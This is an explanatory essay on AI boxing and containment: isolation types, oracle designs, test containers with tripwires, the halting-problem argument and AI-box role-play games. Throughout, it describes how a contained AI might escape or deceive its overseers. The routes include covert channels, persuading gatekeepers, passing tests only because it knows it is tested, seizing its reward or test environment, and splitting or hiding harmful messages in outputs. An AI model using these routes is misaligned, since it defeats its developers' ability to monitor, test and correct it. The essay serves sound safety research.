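# Can a capable AI be isolated from human knowledge and the internet and still be useful?

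## What does it mean to isolate an AI, and from what?

AI boxing, or containment, means running an AI on a closed system and restricting what passes in and out. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry by Bloom and Multicore on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes the usual case as a powerful AI that cannot interact with the outside world, apart from limited communication with a human liaison. In the strictest versions, the computer has no internet connection, and the AI has never learned anything about people and can give only narrow answers. Containment was a thought experiment for decades, but developers of the largest AI models now use parts of it daily, mostly while they train and test.

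### Why anyone would box an AI

An AI's aims come from training rather than being written by its developers, and they may differ from what the developers intended. Researchers call a system with such unintended aims misaligned. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) explains why testing a system before relying on it may not be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI about as capable as a person across most tasks.

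One example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to the largest number its memory can hold, 2³¹ − 1. The software that runs the old game on a modern computer may convert the score to a wider number format, in which case an AI that broke out of the game into the host machine could set the score even higher. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have a reason to break out, even though nobody gave it a hostile aim. From there, depending on the server's configuration, it might reach the internet.

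Babcock and colleagues argue that AIs with a wide range of goals would have a reason to pass a test if they could tell they were being tested, even if they lacked the property the test was meant to detect. They would also have a reason to take control of the test environment if they could. The experiments developers need to determine whether a system is safe to test may therefore be unsafe to run. Babcock and colleagues accept that any computer has an off switch. They describe containment as the work of keeping that switch effective against a system that understands its situation, and of preventing the system from misleading developers while they observe it.

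Ten years later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a similar worry as a practical one. It states that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as models become more capable.

A container is also attractive because it is ordinary software and hardware, which engineers can inspect. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) contrast this with methods that act on the AI itself, such as training it to behave well or monitoring its reasoning, which depend on facts about learned behavior that nobody can fully verify. They compare a container to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails, whatever caused the failure. Their guarantee covers actions such as sending data out, deleting files or moving money, but not whether the AI's statements are true. An AI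 with permission to answer questions can therefore mislead people without breaking any of the container's rules.

### Isolation from knowledge, from networks and from people

"Isolated" can mean several things, and arguments about boxing often shift from one meaning to another. Knowledge isolation keeps some or all human knowledge out of what a system learns from. Network isolation cuts a running system off from the internet and other outside computers. Output isolation limits what a system can send out, and to whom.

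Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a formula that helps to show why the differences matter. He scores an agent's intelligence (I), its knowledge relevant to the task (K) and its control (C, the actions it can actually carry out) from 0 to 1, and writes its ability to affect the world as

IKC + KC + C.

The first term stands for discoveries that intelligence makes possible, the middle term for known recipes, and the final C for the effect of access alone. If C is zero, the whole sum is zero, so a perfectly sealed system does no harm and no useful work, however intelligent it is. C remains even when K is zero, because a system with access but no knowledge can still do damage. The formula is a sketch that Luuk builds from plausible assumptions, and nobody has measured its terms in a real system. If it is even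 roughly right, keeping knowledge out of an AI is no substitute for restricting what it can do.

Luuk's K includes everything a system can read with its initial permissions, so it covers both facts learned in training and facts on open web pages. For boxing, it helps to separate the two, because a developer can quickly disconnect a system from the internet, but doing so doesn't remove what the system has already learned.

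Four systems, three in use and one mostly on paper, show that an AI can be isolated in one way but not another. A game program can learn chess or Go just by playing against itself, with nothing from people except the rules. A language model can run behind an air gap, meaning that no network link connects its computer to the outside. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one such product, in which US government agencies run NVIDIA's open models on their own isolated systems and can train them further on their own data. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT combines models with web access and links to other applications. The system that exists mostly on paper is a sealed oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In this version, it would run on a disconnected machine and choose from a few fixed replies.

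| System | Knowledge isolation | Network isolation | Output isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play game program on a public website | Nearly complete: it has only the rules | None | Narrow in form (legal moves), open to any visitor |
| Language model on an air-gapped server | None | Complete | Free text, but only to people with access |
| Chat assistant with web search | None | None | Slight: filters on harmful content |
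| Sealed question-answerer | None required | Complete | Strict: a few fixed replies to chosen readers |

The air-gapped model and the sealed question-answerer may hold exactly the same knowledge, and neither has a network connection, but the air-gapped model can write its readers a persuasive letter. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that however strong a sandbox is (a restricted software environment in which developers run programs they do not trust), an AI that can send text messages might use them to convince a person to change the computer it runs on. An air gap does not prevent this, because the person is already on the same side of the gap as the AI.

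Limits on what a model can read and limits on what it can send out are not fully separate, because a model that can fetch live web pages of its own choosing sends something out with every request. A cached web avoids this by letting the model search a stored copy of pages instead of live sites. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with such a copy.

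### Where isolation can enter the making of a model

The restrictions a developer can apply depend on the model's stage of development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes these stages for current systems.

Teams start building a model by collecting text, images and computer code from across the internet. They then remove duplicates and filter out unwanted material, which can include private information and dangerous knowledge. This is the simplest stage at which to isolate a model from knowledge, since it cannot learn from a document left out of its training data.

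Next, in pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts pieces of text, and after each error an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The model needs no live connection during this process because the data is in the developer's own storage. By the end, however, the weights contain a broad stock of human knowledge. Copying the finished model onto an air-gapped server cuts it off from new information and other computers, but does not remove that knowledge.

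Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the results. Some tasks require the model to run code or use tools, so it acts on real computers before anyone has decided whether to release it. Network isolation is therefore useful during training as well as afterwards. OpenAI distinguishes two barriers: stronger sandboxes for work that runs model-written code, and further controls that keep higher-risk work off the internet even if one layer is breached.

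Finally, developers build a usable system around the model. They may add web search, memory, access to files, or software that lets it plan and carry out long tasks as an agent. These additions need not change the model's weights, so the same model can be a web-connected assistant in one system and an air-gapped adviser in another. Output isolation is also a choice about the surrounding system: how long the model's answers may be, who reads them, and whether a human gatekeeper reviews each one and decides what happens next.

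Developers can change how they isolate a model as it moves from research to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, assigns sandboxes to the research stage, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal use, and protection against misuse to public release. Under this scheme, the company uses containment mainly during research, when it knows least about the model.

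### From leaking programs to captive minds

Computer security had a version of this problem long before AI systems became a concern. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program may do its job perfectly and still leak the data to the program's owner. Lampson wanted to confine the program so that it could pass information only to the customer.

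Lampson listed ways a program can leak information. It can write to a file that its owner reads later, or hide a few bits in the bill for its services. It can open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects, sending one bit at a time. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can read the message from changes in the computer's speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel because nobody meant it to carry information.

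Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop every leak, but Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that a trusted supervisor program control whatever enters each channel that could leak information, though he warned that this might use a lot of resources. A customer willing to accept some leakage could limit its rate instead. He also noted that a program that works when unconfined may not work under confinement, so even this early work recognized a trade-off between security and usefulness.

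The adversary in Lampson's problem was the program's owner, who waited outside to collect the data. The program had no goals of its own. Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, treated the confined machine itself as the adversary in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to the outside, under masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of its own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set it free.

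If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters, ten years inside the house take about five minutes outside, in which the masters might read a couple of pages. The extra speed gives the prisoner a great deal of time to plan but hardly any more conversation with them. The argument therefore depends on how good the advice is, and on whether the prisoner knows enough about its masters to write it. It applies most strongly to an AI that has learned about people and can send them free text, such as a current language model, and hardly at all to a program that learned a game by playing against itself.

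Much of the later debate followed Vinge in asking whether a box could hold a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Bloom and Multicore consider this unlikely in the long term, mainly because the AI might persuade its keeper to release it, a scenario people have explored in a role-playing game. The containment proposals that Babcock and colleagues knew of seemed too burdensome for any project with competitors, so they asked instead whether less burdensome containment could still reduce the risk. The engineering has lagged behind the planning, however. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes running many superintelligences in separate boxes but does not cover how to design a leak-resistant box.

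### A question that evidence can answer

The claim that boxing "works" is too vague to test unless it specifies which tasks it covers, what drawbacks are acceptable, and how capable the system is.

Tasks differ in what they require from outside the model. Proving a theorem may require only what is already in the model's weights and a computer to check the steps. Finding out whether a new drug works requires measurements that reading can't replace, and summarizing this morning's news requires access to that news.

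Babcock and colleagues roughly grade containment by the burden it imposes. Containment is light if it burdens a developer about as much as adopting a software library, medium if it noticeably slows the AI or its development, and heavy if it severely reduces the AI's usefulness. Limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy. An air gap is harder to classify because the burden depends on the AI's work. It might be slight for an AI mathematician but ruinous for an AI travel agent. OpenAI reports that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research.

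Capability may matter most, because it changes which restrictions are adequate. Babcock and colleagues suggest that beyond some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AI, and that beyond a higher level, even its log files need careful handling. They could not say where those levels lie. If they are right, a system should be allowed less output as it becomes more capable, even though that is when people would most want its answers.

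## How would a box work, and could it be guaranteed to hold?

Most published designs for a box are meant to hold an oracle, an AI that answers questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews methods of controlling an oracle and concludes that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". Later designs restrict the oracle's answers, strengthen the software around it, or try to remove its reasons for leaving. One includes a theorem about how the AI will eventually behave. A well-known proof supposedly rules out any guarantee that a box would hold a superintelligence.

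### An oracle in a bunker

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, argues that an oracle has an advantage over an AI that acts freely because its developers have much less to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would disagree about which free-acting AI was safe, since each would want it to hold their own values. They could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. However, even an accurate oracle can push its readers in a particular direction through the content of its answers.

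The physical box is the simplest part. The computer might sit in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, inside a concrete bunker packed with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. The AI has no robot arms and little or no control over anything with moving parts, so it can't build tools. The paper recommends crude barriers over sophisticated ones because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but can't break through a wall without limbs.

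Developers can also restrict information. They might allow the oracle only three answers ("yes", "no" and "undetermined"), which would slow any attempt to manipulate people. They can also reset it after each run to prevent some kinds of long-term plans. According to the paper, limiting what the oracle is told is less promising, because a very capable system could infer a great deal from the questions themselves, and its keepers could not know how much they had revealed. This is a problem for knowledge isolation because people have to ask the oracle questions to get useful answers.

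As another layer of protection, people could ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time, and verify a random sample of the answers. They should choose the sample after the oracle has replied, so that it can't predict which answers they will check. If a thousand sampled answers are all correct, the error rate for the whole batch is probably below about 0.3%. This works well against an oracle that is careless, but badly against one that deliberately gives a harmful answer only rarely. If a batch of 100,000 answers contains a single harmful one, a sample of a thousand will miss it 99% of the time.

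Developers could instead put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if they all choose the same one. The paper describes bait, such as extra computing resources left where the oracle is forbidden to go, as less reliable. Bait may reveal something during early development, but a superintelligence would recognize the trap.

According to the paper, the largest gains are likely to come from shaping the oracle's aims, and few from more work on physical and informational limits, since "we probably already have a good idea of how to do it". One way to shape those aims is reinforcement learning, which can train an AI to behave well without anyone defining "well", but developers then can't read the aims it has learned. An explicit rule is easier to inspect but much harder to write. Even "stay in the box" depends on definitions of space, time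 and cause that the AI must understand in the same way as its makers.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, focused on communication between the AI and people. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had raised the problem of making such a box leakproof. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), Yampolskiy's proposal ranks levels of communication by how much information they share, defines "safe questions", and includes a protocol meant to stop the AI from hiding messages in innocent-looking output. In a very strict version, the AI answers a small number of yes/no questions and the system shuffles the answers before anyone sees them. Yampolskiy claims only that a more secure confinement "might delay" the harm from a superintelligence while people benefit from it.

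### A container for running tests

Babcock and colleagues (2017) agree with critics that containment is not a long-term solution. They treat it as a tool for testing AIs whose safety would eventually depend on something else. They mention value learning, in which an AI works out what people value and promotes it, and corrigibility, which means that an AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist them. An AI with both properties would not need a box, but developers are unlikely to get them right on the first attempt, so the box is meant to contain the attempts that go wrong.

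A container for testing has to do more than keep the AI in, because researchers also need results they can trust. Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements in 2016:

- The container blocks unintended inputs and outputs.
- It protects log files, so a developer who inspects the AI sees the real computation and not a version the AI has chosen to present.
- It supports reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the AI down when something looks wrong. The AI can't remove these tripwires or study them in detail.
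- Researchers can rerun a test on the same inputs and get the same result.
- They can restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards.
- Experiments running at the same time can't communicate with each other.

An air gap reduces the number of ways in and out but does not protect the test data or the hardware. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, though Babcock and colleagues believed developers could build such software, mostly from existing parts.

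Tripwires come in two types. A technical tripwire monitors how the program runs, and might go off if the AI modified its own code. A semantic tripwire checks the AI's plans for something specific, such as an intention to deceive its developers, so designing one requires detailed knowledge of how that AI represents its plans. Either type can fail if an impatient developer ignores it or turns it off because it seems to go off for no reason.

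Babcock and colleagues found that every major product for sandboxing or for running virtual machines (software imitations of a separate computer) had had critical security flaws discovered within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any would withstand a superhuman intelligence. They proposed stacking several dissimilar mechanisms, so that a flaw in one doesn't defeat the whole container, and adding alarms that let developers shut the AI down while it is still working on the next layer. Large AI systems are harder to contain because they run on many linked computers with graphics chips, and the chips' complicated driver software needs deep access to the machine.

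The 2017 paper also gives examples of light, medium and heavy containment, with a way of keeping sensitive information from the AI at each level.

| Level | Examples | How to limit what the AI learns |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines | A content filter, plus the researchers' own discretion |
| Medium | Stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; extra outside supervision, tested with drills; specialized hardware | Contact only with a virtual environment that holds few clues about the outside |
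| Heavy | A few yes/no answers in shuffled order; running the AI entirely in encrypted form; a data center in a very inaccessible place | Placing all of the AI's computation in a virtual world, with a theoretical guarantee that the world reveals nothing significant about the real one |

The restrictions in the last column conflict with value learning. An AI can't learn what people value without information about their preferences, and that information would also help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues suggest that some of this information might be enough for value learning but not for manipulation, but they leave the question open. Even the light level would withhold books on psychology and manuals on computer security. Current language models don't meet it, because they are pretrained on web text that includes a great deal of such material.

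### An agent with nothing to gain outside

The designs so far assume that the AI may have an incentive to get out. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to design an AI without that incentive. In reinforcement learning, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes its reward would do better by taking control of whatever delivers the reward and neutralizing anyone who might interfere. As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI.

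BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The work is divided into episodes of m steps. In episode i, the agent chooses actions to maximize the expected value of

r(i,0) + r(i,1) + … + r(i,m−1),

which is the total reward from that episode alone. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero.

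BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator leaves the room. By then every reward in the sum is fixed, so no change in the outside world can increase the sum. The agent therefore gains nothing from power outside the room, even if it has worked out exactly how to get it. The operator is there to judge results, not to guard the agent, because some tasks, such as proposing a promising research agenda, need a person's judgment.

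Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The agent acts on learned beliefs about its rewards. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that its reward is the number the computer has stored. The two hypotheses make identical predictions as long as nobody has ever altered the stored number. But somebody outside could alter it later, and an agent that held the second belief might care about that.

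Their solution is to make the agent favor world-models (hypotheses about how actions lead to observations and rewards) that need little memory during an episode. A world-model that uses ℓ memory cells in an episode gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. A model in which the outside world keeps changing during the episode has to store the state of that world, so it should need more cells than one in which the outside is frozen until the door opens.

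A world-model is "benign" if an episode's rewards in it don't depend on any effects the episode's actions have outside the room. The safety theorem states that the probability that the agent plans only with benign models from some episode onward approaches 1 as β approaches zero. Another theorem states that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, a separate person who chooses its actions in exploratory episodes. These episodes become rarer as the agent has less to learn from them.

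Both theorems depend on assumptions, some much harder to meet than others. The sealed room may be the easiest. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the whole structure. If pressure sensors detect a breach, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the setup. They consider this "well within the budget of a nation or a large company" and much less dangerous for the operator than coal mining.

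A much harder assumption to satisfy is that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. The agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives to it, and Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable". They hope designers of practical systems can borrow its features, but any system that did so would need its own proof.

The memory assumption is harder to judge. It requires every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign to use more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared programs that succeeded at ten simple control tasks. The programs generally used larger networks for larger environments, from 20 units in the widest layer for a car on a hill to 1,600 for a walking robot on rough ground. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that this settles the question, and the tasks are much simpler than modeling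 a room, an operator and the world outside.

The theorem also guarantees good behavior only from some unspecified episode onward. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there.

Even a BoMAI that met every assumption would have limits as an adviser. The operator has to score each answer before leaving the room, so the agent learns to be convincing, and correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognize it. If it proposes a drug, the reward for that episode can't depend on a trial outside the room. Cohen and colleagues suggest that after a proposal fails, a better-informed team could return and ask for the best argument against the next one. They think people can correct such deception by tinkering,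 because the agent isn't seeking power. A faulty design could still hurt people before anyone found the fault.

### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their paper in 2021. The argument starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. The rest is short:

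1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that can always tell whether running program R on input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, carries out a harmful action.
3. T runs in isolation and harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. Its answer also reveals whether T stops on I.
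5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program and has at least one harmful action available. A perfect control would block the AI when it was going to do harm and let it run otherwise. Such a control would require the checker, so they conclude that nobody can build it. They add that Rice's theorem, a more general result, rules out a universal test even for whether a program is superintelligent.

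The proof that no universal checker exists is sound, but it has weaker implications for boxes than the paper's title suggests, because it rules out only a single method that works for *every* program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm may still solve the halting problem for some inputs. For example, a program that just prints "yes" and stops will clearly halt. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, but he accepts that they can verify and completely control a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

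One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that leaves the most marks on its tape before stopping. They reported that about 40 five-state programs were believed never to stop, but that nobody had proved it. No general method for finding busy beavers can exist, but in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved every five-state program with a computer-checked proof. A superintelligence would be vastly harder to analyze than a five-state program, but the theorem alone does not show that analyzing one particular system is impossible.

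A box also doesn't need to be right every time, because its designers can let it block many harmless actions as long as it blocks the harmful ones too. For example, it can cut off every program after an hour, and designers can check whether a program stops within an hour by running it for that long. Designers can also remove the harmful action in step 2 instead of predicting whether the AI will take it. Moon and Varshney's containment verification takes this approach, with engineers proving facts about the container that hold whatever the AI inside it does.

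Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. People would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, which would mean giving it powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a serious objection, but it is about usefulness and doesn't follow from the halting problem. How serious it is depends on the task. An AI that only proves theorems doesn't need to know the state of the world, but one that gives advice on an epidemic does, and nobody can predict from a proof about its container what people will do with that advice. Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for practical purposes that these won't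 cause a catastrophe, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

### The person at the screen

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, challenged people who were sure they would never release a boxed AI. He played the AI, his opponent played the gatekeeper, and they talked in a private text channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper hadn't released him by the end.

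He wrote down full rules after those two games. The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money. A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

The wiki entry *AI-box experiment* reports that Yudkowsky played five games. He won the first two, then lost two of the next three, which had stakes of up to $5,000. Others have since played, with mixed results. The gatekeeper lost in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* and won in the game described in *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*.

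Three wins are enough to show that a determined gatekeeper can be talked into opening the box. They are almost useless for estimating how often it would happen, because Yudkowsky played only a handful of games, against opponents he accepted because they held a particular view. He himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He says he keeps the transcripts secret because people who read one would insist that *they* wouldn't have given in. He may be right, but without transcripts nobody can check what happened. Nor can anyone tell whether the same conversation would have worked on a trained guard, or whether it worked only because releasing a pretend AI does no damage.

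The game differs from a real laboratory in ways that help each side. The gatekeeper decides alone whether to release the AI and can't consult real colleagues, and the AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI. A laboratory could require several people to agree, and Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee. But a real AI might be far more persuasive than a person, have months instead of hours, and benefit from tricks that don't count in the game.

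*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) has since measured AI persuasion with much larger samples, testing 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Making models larger or tailoring messages to individuals had less effect. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy.

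These results suggest that a boxed model's persuasiveness depends partly on what its developers trained it to do, and that a gatekeeper shouldn't assume a convincing answer is accurate. The figures don't measure how likely a gatekeeper would be to open a box. The participants were members of the public giving political opinions, and changing such an opinion is presumably easier than getting an employee to break a security rule.

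An AI may not need to persuade anyone to release it. Babcock and colleagues warn that an employee might release an AI deliberately, for ideological reasons, and that a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. They see one advantage over ordinary office security, because very few people need to deal with the AI directly and a laboratory can screen and train them carefully.

### One layer among several

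*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that imperfect precautions, including a box that might fail, are still useful. A good physical box would leave manipulating people as the AI's only way out, which is a considerable improvement over giving the AI access to a factory. Developers can then add other controls, such as restricted answers, random checks and training that shapes the AI's aims.

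Safeguards around a capable AI are unlikely to be fully independent. If they were, three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in a thousand. But an AI that can find a flaw in one piece of software may be able to find one in the next, and the same tired operator may be responsible for every safeguard. Babcock and colleagues therefore want safeguards that differ from one another.

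Yampolskiy considers such improvements insufficient for existential dangers, where he writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety". If a single failure would be final, even one chance in a thousand is far too high, though still better than one in ten, especially if developers take that risk again with every new system. His argument counts against relying on a box to make a superintelligence safe, but much less against using one to test weaker systems, where developers can survive a failure and learn from it.

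A more difficult objection is that, even if the box holds, an AI that makes no attempt to cheat on its tests may behave well only because it is in the box. BoMAI's good behavior, for example, depends on the room, the door and the short episodes. If developers gave a similar agent rewards over many years and let it act in the open, it would again have a reason to seize control of those rewards. Developers could not learn how it would behave then from its episodes in the sealed room, even if it had behaved perfectly in a thousand of them.

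A language model might keep the habits it showed in the box after its release, because training shaped those habits and release doesn't change its weights. However, it gains tools, contacts and opportunities that it never had during the tests. Developers can loosen the restrictions gradually and monitor the model at each stage, but each time they loosen them, they rely on evidence from a more restricted setting.

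## How much useful work can pass through a narrow output?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, think engineering can't make a boxed superintelligence both safe and useful. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, they accept that developers could easily keep an AI from affecting the world by burying the computer in a dozen meters of concrete and never letting anyone near it. But that AI couldn't cure cancer or invent anything. They argue that any channel wide enough to let a cure out would also let the AI do things its developers don't want.

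Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Alice, the only person allowed to talk to the AI. Her employers hope she will bring back technology that no human could have invented, and building it almost certainly means carrying out many steps she doesn't understand. They conclude that the AI now has arms and legs, which people just happen to call "Alice". Their argument holds even if Alice isn't gullible, because her job is already to follow the AI's instructions. The AI doesn't need to talk her into opening the box, as it does in Yudkowsky's role-playing game.

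The argument depends on Alice being unable to tell useful outputs from harmful ones. If she could, she would keep the useful ones and discard the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares say that checking a superintelligence's invention would be like checking a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick you. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* raises a similar concern about brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills" inside.

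That premise is plausible for a machine nobody understands, but much less plausible for a single number or a choice between two chemicals. Some oracle designs try to use this difference.

### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from assumptions as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares's. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and at least one message it could send would get it released, so it will send that message. Developers could remove its motive for doing so by switching it off before anyone reads its answer, but then it would have no reason to give a good answer either.

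Their "counterfactual oracle" gets around this by scoring only answers that nobody reads:

1. People ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. Usually, the system then shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens instead. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the oracle on its accuracy.

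The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for an honest estimate. One common choice is −(F − o)², which penalizes the squared error. The oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. As with BoMAI, the reward is already fixed before the answer can affect the outside world, so a message that would persuade a reader to open the box earns nothing.

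The same design removes the oracle's incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), this is because what happens in the world where people read the answer doesn't affect the oracle's reward.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the prediction can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction was public, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, and an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have learned to make it. The counterfactual oracle learned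 to predict 6. Its error fell to zero in the erasure episodes but not in the public ones.

This is an advantage for warnings, because someone who wants to prevent next winter's epidemic needs to know what will happen if nobody acts on the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. Users of that variant wouldn't lose any real answers, although the forecasts would presumably be only as accurate as the imagined world.

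The original design needs many questions because the oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, a thousand scored examples require about 100,000 questions. An automatic system must also be able to score the answers. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment without having seen the prediction. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and base its answer on what they would do with the second oracle's answer.

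Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof also applies only to an oracle that maximizes its reward. The design doesn't limit how much the oracle writes, so a misaligned oracle could use long outputs to pursue its own aims.

### One choice from a list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people write a list of answers they consider safe, and the oracle picks one. A choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from 1,024 options carries at most ten.

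A ten-bit answer can save years of work. Suppose a battery laboratory has 1,024 candidate chemicals, one of which works, and needs a week to test each. Testing them in random order would take almost ten years on average. If an oracle used ten bits to name the right one, the laboratory would need only a week. A wrong answer would waste a week. The worst a hostile oracle could do is choose the most dangerous chemical on the list, which chemists wrote and could screen beforehand.

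Suppose the oracle instead designs the whole battery and the factory to make it, and delivers the plans in a one-megabyte file. The file holds 8 million bits, 800,000 times as many as the choice from the list. There are 2 to the power of 8 million possible files, a number with about 2.4 million digits. No chemist can screen them all in advance, so somebody has to judge the design after it arrives, and that person is in Alice's position. Sending the file in ten-bit answers, one an hour, would not help, because it would take 91 years and deliver the same design.

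Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a smaller case of this problem. Suppose people trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can verify the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before they start the other. If they can check only the complete answer, the two oracles could each contribute half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it cared about later rewards, so each oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer.

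The list can include questions with no obvious right answer. To learn which of several research projects deserves money, people could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if they judge that subjectively. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it happen, as when a tip leads investors to buy a stock.

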